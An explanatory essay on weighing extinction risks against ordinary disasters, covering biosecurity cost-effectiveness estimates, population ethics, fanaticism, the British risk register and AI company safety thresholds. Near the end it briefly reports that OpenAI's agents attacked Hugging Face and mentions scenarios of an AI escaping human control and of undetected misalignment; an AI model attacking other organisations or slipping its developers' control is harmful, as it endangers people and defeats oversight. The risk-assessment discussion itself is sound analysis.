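To quantify the argument in the case of biological risks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three estimates of the chance of extinction, which they describe as first guesses.

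| Model | How they got the estimate | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median answers to the 2008 Oxford survey | 0.05% to 2% |
| 2 | Gryphon Scientific's figures for laboratory research, times an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a resulting pandemic ends humanity | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| 3 | Power laws for past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

In Model 3, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one biological terrorist attack a year. Under the power law, each attack has a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assume that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they assume that a new war starts every two years and that about 0.01% of wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They attribute a tenth of the wars of that size to biological weapons and assume that a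 tenth of these would end in extinction, which gives an annual risk of 0.5 in a million.

The two ends of the ranges for Models 1 and 3 are estimates of different risks, not upper and lower bounds on the same one. Model 1's lower figure is for natural pandemics, and its upper figure is for engineered ones. Model 3's figures are for wars and terrorism, so the total risk would be their sum, about 0.019% a century. Model 2's range covers a single risk, but it is proportional to the 1 in 10,000 figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider conservative and "somewhat arbitrary".

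### What would $250 billion buy?

They then ask what it costs to save one year of life:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes.

The programme would bring health systems for people and animals up to minimum international standards. The World Bank estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year at first and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost over a century at $250 billion. They assume that the programme would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone capable of causing extinction would probably design the pathogen to defeat medicine.

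For the life-years lost, they suppose that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. They round the result to 10¹⁶ life-years. The lowest risk in Model 2 then gives:

$250 billion ÷ (0.0000016 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) ≈ $1,600 per life-year

For comparison, they use a representative disaster, one biological attack per century that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people. Assuming that each victim loses 50 years of life, preventing such attacks costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year saved. Preventing extinction costs less than a hundredth of that even at $1,600 per life-year, so they conclude that it is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity work.

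| | All future lives | Discounted at 1% a year | Discounted at 5% a year | Present lives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 | $3,000–$125,000 |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million | $0.8 million–$39 million |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 | $0.4 million–$1.3 million |

The two middle columns discount later costs and benefits, for policymakers who care mainly about the near future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary healthcare is then more cost-effective under Models 2 and 3, since rich countries can typically gain a year of healthy life for under $100,000. They maintain that preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than preventing small attacks. This is true for attacks that kill up to ten people, where a life-year costs at least $25 million, but not always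 for the indicative disaster, because Model 2's discounted costs reach $16 million.

The last column is a recalculation that Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not publish. It replaces 10¹⁶ life-years with the 400 billion that 8 billion people would lose at 50 years each, which raises the cost per life-year 25,000-fold. With this change, preventing extinction has a large advantage over preventing the indicative disaster only if the survey's 2% is right. Under Model 3, the two are about level, and under Model 2, preventing extinction ranges from about level to much worse. The advantage of at least 100 times therefore depends on counting future lives or accepting the highest estimate of the risk.

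It also depends on the comparison with attacks that kill at most 100,000 people. Another COVID-19 is a much harder competitor. At case A's 2% a year, we should expect two such pandemics a century, each with 20 million deaths. If each victim loses 50 years and the programme prevents 20% of the deaths, the same formula gives:

$250 billion ÷ (2 × 1 billion × 0.2) = $625 per life-year

That is cheaper than every figure in the last column. Even with all future lives included, Model 2's costs range from a twentieth of $625 to two and a half times as much. (Many victims of COVID-19 were old, and if each lost only 10 years the cost would be about $3,100.)

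A programme designed to prevent human extinction could do so better than general healthcare, which was never designed for that purpose. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest plans for redirecting most of the economy to fighting a pandemic, and medical tools that can be adapted to any pathogen. They also point out that some prevention is cheap. When they wrote, the treaty banning biological weapons had a support staff of three and a yearly budget under $1 million, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had about $77 million. But they want more research before anyone spends large sums based on such rough estimates.

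### Do people who may never exist count?

One objection is that never existing harms nobody. Philosophers use the term neutrality for the view that making people happy is good, but adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Johnson takes the opposite view when she argues for government action, counting people who would otherwise never be born among those who benefit from preventing extinction, provided that their lives would be worth living.

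Lives full of suffering are a problem for neutrality. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer constantly and then die, even though the child doesn't exist yet. If a possible person's suffering is a reason not to create them, a defender of neutrality has to explain why their happiness isn't a reason to create them.

Someone who accepts neutrality can still think extinction is worse than its death toll. *High risk, low reward* lists other losses, such as the end of all cultures, art and science, and the unfinished projects of people now alive. These are real losses to us, but it is hard to see how they could make extinction 25,000 times worse than the deaths alone, as counting 10¹⁶ life-years does.

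Another option is to give future lives less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 430 years from now, a conclusion few people would accept. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that most in-depth philosophical work on the topic rejects giving future generations less inherent value. A better reason to discount the distant future is that humanity may not survive that long.

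### How long would humanity last anyway?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. He objects that preventing extinction by a pathogen gains humanity a million years only if nothing else destroys it in that time. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries.

Let r be the chance of extinction from all causes in each century. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years per century, and the expected future is:

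10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = 10¹² × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, this comes to 4 trillion life-years, 1/2,500 of the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie use. If r is 1%, it comes to 99 trillion, about 1/100 of their figure.

Thorstad also objects to assuming that action today lowers the risk in distant centuries. He recalculates the cost of the $250 billion programme, assuming that it cuts biological extinction risk by 1% only in the present century, the period the money pays for.

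| | No other risk of extinction | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, engineered pandemics | $0.125 | impossible | $250 |
| Model 1, natural pandemics | $5 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $3,000–$150,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

(One entry is impossible because a 2% risk from engineered pandemics can't be part of a 1% total. The figures for natural pandemics correct a slip in Thorstad's table, which uses 0.5% where the survey had 0.05%.)

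The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life, which Thorstad converts to about $100 per life-year. Every figure in the last two columns is higher than that.

*High risk, low reward* concludes from the same mathematics that if the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more risk, but the future we can expect to gain is shorter, and the two effects cancel out exactly. So believing that extinction is very likely doesn't strengthen the case for preventing it, unless we also expect the danger to pass.

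Many of them do expect that. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in unusual danger until it learns to manage new technology, and the risk then falls to a very low level. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. The value falls to 3 centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and to a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

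The risk might fall that far if humanity becomes wiser, as Ord hopes, following the astronomer Carl Sagan. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. *High risk, low reward* raises two doubts about his model. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about technologies such as AI and biotechnology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

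These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the argument for preventing extinction doesn't require much confidence. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, that possibility adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of cutting the risk by a tenth, which is 16 times the value without it. This reply works only if a probability as high as 1% is justified, and nearly all the value then depends on an outcome that is 99% likely not to happen.

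The future population may also be smaller than 10 billion. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, even without a catastrophe, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born if birth rates settled at 1.66 children per woman. Nobody can predict birth rates centuries ahead, so the projection is a better reason not to treat 10 billion as the default than to adopt any particular number.

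### How likely must extinction be to matter more than another COVID-19?

Case A causes 400,000 expected deaths a year, or 20 million life-years if each victim loses 50 years. The break-even probability for extinction varies enormously with the assumed future:

| What extinction would cost | Life-years lost | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives only | 400 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
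| Present lives and 30 billion more people, each living 80 years | 2.8 trillion | 1 in 140,000 |
| 10 billion people, with a 20% risk of extinction per century | 4 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 billion people, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | 99 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| 10 billion people for a million years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 500 million |

By the 2022 superforecasters' estimate, extinction caused by AI matches another COVID-19 in expected harm even if we count only people now alive. Someone who accepts that estimate can therefore worry about AI without any view on future generations. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01% by 2100, or about 1 in 750,000 a year. That is too low to match another COVID-19 in the first three rows of the table, but easily high enough in the last two. To rank extinction by a pathogen above another COVID-19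 on these forecasts, you would have to think that future lives count and that humanity would probably survive for many centuries.

Counting a very long future also makes case B much more severe, because the pandemic has a slight chance of leading to extinction. If the future holds 10¹⁶ life-years and only 1 in 200,000 such pandemics ended humanity, the expected loss of future life would equal the loss from the billion deaths. The ranking would then depend on whether the true share is 1 in 200,000 or a hundred times smaller, which no evidence could establish.

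### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Some critics think it is a mistake to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values at all. Bostrom illustrated the problem in a 2009 story, "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal gives the promise even a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the reward is worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet.

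Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of a vast good to a modest good that is certain. Harris gives an example in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*. A donor can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or give it to a charity that hopes to simulate human brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The simulation project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value is higher than that of the nets because success would be worth so much.

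In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that any rule for refusing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit has a drawback, even though refusing seems sensible. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance by a thousandth of its value. The person makes 50,000 exchanges and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

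Each exchange looks like a good deal, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that we can respond in only three ways. We can be "reckless" and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. We can be "timid" and refuse some exchange, however large the reward, to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

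A timid person might say that there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be, so that eventually a life ten times longer or a future ten times larger is hardly any better. But then the value of saving lives today depends on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how many good lives there have been in the past. Wilkinson (2020) points out in *In defense of fanaticism* that on views which avoid fanaticism, the right choice now can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Reckless theories have a different problem, because according to Beckstead and Thomas they imply that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward that is certain.

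Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also finds that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse. But he needs much more contentious premises to reach even a weak form of fanaticism. The debate shows that expected value has no obviously better replacement for extreme cases, but not that we should trust it there.

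### Can we simply ignore tiny probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a game that almost always pays little, even though its average prize is infinite. The rule lets us refuse Pascal's mugger. It is also a form of timidity, because one of the devil's exchanges will lower the ticket's chance of winning below the threshold, and the rule will then treat the ticket as worthless.

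A rule for ignoring small chances needs a threshold, and what it ignores then depends on how we describe a danger. Suppose a government ignores chances below 1 in a million. An analyst reports a 1 in 100,000 chance that an engineered pandemic ends humanity, and the government acts. A more careful analyst divides the same danger into 1,000 scenarios with different culprits and methods, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million. The government now ignores all of them, although the danger hasn't changed.

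The same government would turn down a cheap safety measure that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. It would turn down a thousand such measures in a row, even though together they would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If two vaccines cost the same but one also protected people in an emergency that had a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, the government would have no reason under the rule to prefer that one.

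A defender of the rule could apply the threshold to the total chance of extinction and to all the safety measures combined. That would solve the problem in these examples, but the defender would still have to explain which dangers and which measures to count together.

### Are the disputed probabilities that small?

Most published estimates of extinction risk are far higher than the mugger's one in a quadrillion. A programme's chance of preventing extinction is smaller than the risk itself, because the programme removes only part of that risk. Under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, spending $250 billion would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction if the survey's 2% estimate for engineered pandemics is right. The chance is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 700,000 under Model 3, and can be as low as 1 in 60 million under Model 2.

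People often act on chances of this size. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare acting on a one in a million chance of averting catastrophe with wearing a seatbelt or a bicycle helmet, which nobody considers fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is reasonable but denies that this justifies *any* sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. That seems right, because wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice. The comparison supports precautions against extinction that require little sacrifice much better than it supports giving up a large and certain benefit to other people.

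The mugger can also raise his offer without giving Pascal any new evidence. Estimates of extinction risk can at least be revised using evidence about what pathogens, AI systems and attackers can do. The more pressing doubt about Model 2 is whether anyone has good grounds for the 1 in 10,000 figure. If it is a guess, Model 2 has a problem regardless of how small probabilities should be treated.

Fanaticism becomes a more serious worry when an individual donor makes the calculation. A gift of $2,500 is a hundred-millionth of the $250 billion programme. If its effect is proportional, the gift has a 1 in 500 billion chance of preventing extinction using the survey's 2%, and a 1 in 6 quadrillion chance using the bottom of Model 2's range. A rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a trillion would allow the donation on the first estimate and forbid it on the second, but would allow governments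 to fund the whole programme on either. It would be odd if a programme were worth funding but every contribution to it were a mistake. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that the case for giving priority to the far future survives even if we discount small probabilities. At least for shared projects, it makes more sense to ask whether the contributors together are getting good value, since each donor's share of the cost is as small as their share of the effect.

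## How do governments and AI companies combine chance and severity?

A government has to prepare for dozens of dangers at once, even though philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities and future generations. The British government compares dangers on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. AI companies mostly start from severity. They name a kind of harm that would be intolerable and add safeguards once an AI model could contribute to it.

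### The British risk matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) appeared on 14 July 2026. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. This is the worst plausible version of the event, once they have set aside highly unlikely extremes. They then give it two scores:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
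|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood is the chance within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. An attack and a flood with the same likelihood score can therefore have different yearly chances. A 1% likelihood means 0.5% a year for the attack but 0.2% a year for the flood. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven categories, including harm to people, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

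Officials rate the impact of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. This is equivalent to a yearly chance of 1.0–5.6%, which overlaps with the 1–3% estimated above for another COVID-19.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), a second British body, gives a higher figure. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers health threats over the next five years in more detail. It puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, according to Le Net (2026) in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The two figures needn't conflict if UKHSA's includes milder pandemics. *Global health 2050* counts six milder outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. That makes eight in about a century, which implies a roughly one-in-three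 chance of at least one over five years.

The register is much less informative about a deliberate release. It has three entries for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one of which is scored as catastrophic, like the pandemic, but less likely. The guide does not separate contagious diseases from the other weapons, and it says that the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the published register. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from an older edition, averages several scenarios to give one position on the matrix, so readers cannot tell from it how likely officials think a pandemic caused by a home-made pathogen is. It also says that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or explosives.

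AI does not have its own cell among the register's most significant risks. Officials class it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and they assess it by a different method. They also have to show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This approach suits gradual harms and AI misuse, but an AI system that escaped human control and caused mass death within weeks would be a sudden emergency by the government's definition.

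### How a matrix can rank the smaller risk higher

According to the guide, standard scales allow people to "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The risk analyst Tony Cox disputed this kind of claim in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He proved that a matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected harm. A matrix can even do worse than choosing at random if the more severe risks are the less likely ones.

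A small matrix shows this. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and an analyst splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard is "high" if both numbers are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. Suppose also that the two numbers sum to 0.75 for every hazard, so more severe hazards are always less likely.

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
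| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated "medium" has a smaller expected harm than every hazard rated "low", so a planner who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose the order at random.

Technological catastrophes fit this pattern, because the worst outcomes are generally thought to be the least likely. On the British scales, the invented ordinary pandemic (case A) has a likelihood score of 4, because its chance is 2% a year, or about 10% in five years. The invented home-made pathogen (case B) and AI catastrophe (case C) each have a 0.01% chance a year, so they score 1 over either two years or five. All three are rated catastrophic. The matrix therefore puts case A well above case C, although case C has twice the expected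 deaths. It also puts cases B and C in the same position, although case C is eight times as severe.

The problem lies at the two ends of the scales. The top impact band has no upper limit, so a billion deaths score no higher than 20 million. The bottom likelihood band has no lower limit, so 1 in 600 scores the same as 1 in a billion. The AI catastrophe would need a yearly chance of about 0.04% to leave the bottom band, and at that probability its expected harm would be eight times that of case A. More bands at both ends would help, although any band wide enough to be useful would still group unequal risks.

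The register can be defended as mainly a planning tool. According to the guide, the government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as overwhelmed hospitals and failing services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams for any of them. A planner deciding how many hospital beds to have ready doesn't need to know the expected harm of human extinction. But the reasonable worst case leaves out the extremes, and in Madhav and colleagues' simulations a small fraction of epidemics caused most of the expected deaths. That makes the register a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing pandemics.

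A position on the grid also doesn't show how good the evidence is. Righetti claims that strong AI help would move lone-attacker epidemics into a more worrying category of the British register. His central figures support this, with the two-year chance rising from about 0.3% to 2% and the score from 2 to 3. But his 90% range for the two-year chance covers three of the five bands in both cases, running from 0.04% to 2.8% at the baseline and from 0.3% to 24% with AI help.

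RAND, a policy research institute, gave probability a smaller role in its 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the American government in response to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The assessment covers pandemics, AI, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It discusses uncertainty at length and explains why it does not focus on probabilities. For supervolcanoes, for example, it describes what is known about the causes, the likelihood of an eruption, and its local and global effects. A single grid would make supervolcanoes and AI look equally well measured, even though geologists can date past eruptions and there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. However, a reader who has to divide a budget between pandemics and AI gets no expected harms to compare.

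### OpenAI's "severe harm" and California's law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must add safeguards to a new model. By "severe harm" it means an outcome in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or in which economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an AI capability closely only if it could lead to harm on that scale and meets four other conditions. There must be an identifiable way for the harm to occur, and the company must be able to test for the capability. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

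OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI expects High models to make attacks by non-state groups more frequent, and thinks Critical models could lead to millions of deaths. A High model needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

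This framework describes probability only in words. A High capability "significantly" increases an existing risk, and safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI's safety advisers consider how likely severe harm would be with the safeguards in place, but the company has not set a numerical limit on that likelihood. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, makes a similar criticism of the security rules. They are mostly general principles, so outsiders can't easily judge how secure the company is. The review suggests that OpenAI publish the results of attempted break-ins, or name the attacks it believes it can withstand and explain why.

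In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI said it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach a Critical level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release.

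California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The words "foreseeable" and "material" exclude far-fetched dangers but do not specify a probability.

To comply with this law and with European rules, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It adopts the limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It also says that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is closer to an expected-harm calculation than anything in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI does not say how improbable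 a disaster of a given size must be for OpenAI to accept the risk.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its thresholds on what a model can do. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it many times. The policy began as conditional promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Its two levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns help with novel ones.

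Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

According to evidence quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, teams of experts used the model to write reports on a technical task, and graders have never given such a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The blogger agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have reached it. Anthropic also revised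 the definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, so we can't safely compare findings from before and after that date.

A capability threshold can be applied without stating the probability of an attack, which leaves outsiders no estimate to dispute. But it may depend on another disputed number, the test result that would change the verdict on capability, and outsiders can't check that verdict unless they know the number.

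Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does discuss probability when it assesses misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Expected harm is the right quantity for comparing risks, but there is no agreed threshold for "low". Someone could call case B's 100,000 expected deaths a year low compared with case A's, which are four times as high, or alarming in themselves.

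### Do 12,000 extra deaths a year count as severe harm?

In Righetti's main scenario, strong AI help raises his median estimate of deaths from lone-attacker epidemics from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Analysts commonly convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept to slightly increase it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti's figures imply about $8 million per death. Righetti's online summary gives different figures, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, which imply $12 million per death.

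The thresholds themselves pair deaths with money, and dividing one by the other shows how loosely the two are connected:

| Source | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's report | 12,000 | $100 billion | 8 million |
| Righetti's online summary | 10,000 | $120 billion | 12 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | 20 million |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About 100 million |
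| Saeri and colleagues' "catastrophic" level | 1 million | $100 billion | 100,000 |

In the last three rows, either deaths or money can meet a threshold. The figures are not meant as an exchange rate between the two, and using them that way gives answers that differ by a factor of 1,000. The scale of Saeri and colleagues implies a rate of $100,000 per death, which would value 12,000 deaths at only $1.2 billion.

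Righetti's conversion of deaths into dollars is unnecessary, because 12,000 deaths already count as "thousands" under OpenAI's definition. It also weakens the claim, because OpenAI's financial limit is hundreds of billions of dollars, not $100 billion. That limit refers to economic damage, whereas the value of a statistical life mostly measures how much people want to stay alive. A real epidemic would also cause economic damage, which the conversion leaves out.

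A more basic problem is that a yearly average and a severity threshold measure different things. OpenAI's definition concerns the harm that would occur if things went wrong. In his model, Righetti counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, so any one of them would easily meet that definition, whether its chance was 1% or one in a million a year.

Comparing yearly averages with the threshold instead could give absurd results. An AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people but had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year would average 80 deaths a year, far below "thousands". A product fault that killed 5,000 people a year in separate accidents would meet the threshold, although no single accident came near it.

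Righetti's calculation is still useful for judging whether a model *meaningfully increases* the risk of severe harm, which is another part of OpenAI's framework. The extra deaths per year are a sensible measure of that increase. The framework doesn't define how large an increase is meaningful, so Righetti in effect uses its figure for severity. A company could adopt his approach explicitly, for example by promising not to release a model that adds more than 1,000 expected deaths a year. It would then have to use the average of the possible outcomes, not the median. On the rough averages calculated earlier for Righetti's model, strong AI help adds about 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, valued at $400 billion to $600 billion at his rate. If his inputs are right, the case for his conclusion that the risk is large enough to need safeguards is therefore stronger than his figures suggest.

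### What a severity threshold can't decide

A company can apply a severity threshold without settling how many people want to cause an epidemic or whether they would succeed. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it didn't have to estimate the chance of a disastrous attack first. If it had waited for agreement on that probability, an attack might have happened in the meantime. OpenAI also says in its governance framework that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were.

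The threshold for severe harm doesn't help a company choose between two risks that both exceed it. Suppose one model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and another adds 0.01 points to the yearly chance of one that kills a billion. Both models could cause severe harm, but the first adds 500 expected deaths a year and the second adds 100,000, so a company with one team of safety specialists should probably assign them to the second.

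A framework for severe harms can also leave out harms that are likely but less severe. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it under other policies. This division may be reasonable, but it means the framework's list of priorities does not rank every harm the company's models might cause.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for explicit limits on how much risk is acceptable, which they call risk thresholds. One example might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because capabilities matter for the risk they create. Their main reservation is that risk is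 harder to estimate reliably than capability. They therefore advise companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Righetti's numbers can show how this would work. Suppose a company decides that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic. In his main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and adds about 0.9 points. If the added risk were proportional to the number of newly capable graduates, the company would have to stop at about 1% more graduates. (This is crude, because Righetti changes several other inputs in the same scenario.)

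Testing for such a small effect would be very hard. By a standard formula, a randomised trial needs about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 in each group, but the trial published in February 2026 had 153 people in total. So a strict risk limit might be impossible to check in the laboratory, and a company would have to rely on cheaper written tests whose connection to real attacks is uncertain.

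Critics can also object that a company would be estimating the risk of its own product. In the dispute about virus laboratories, the lowest estimate came from a scientist who did the research himself, and was about 40 million times lower than one critic's estimate. A company under pressure to release a model could meet almost any risk limit by choosing favourable inputs.

That is a strong reason to have outsiders check the estimates, but a weaker reason to stop making them. Anyone who approves a model's release with certain safeguards has already judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the company writes that judgement down as a probability, other people can see which input they disagree with, as Righetti's reviewers could. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set the limits. One reason to agree is that the company profits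 from a release, while most of the people who might die in an epidemic have no say in it.

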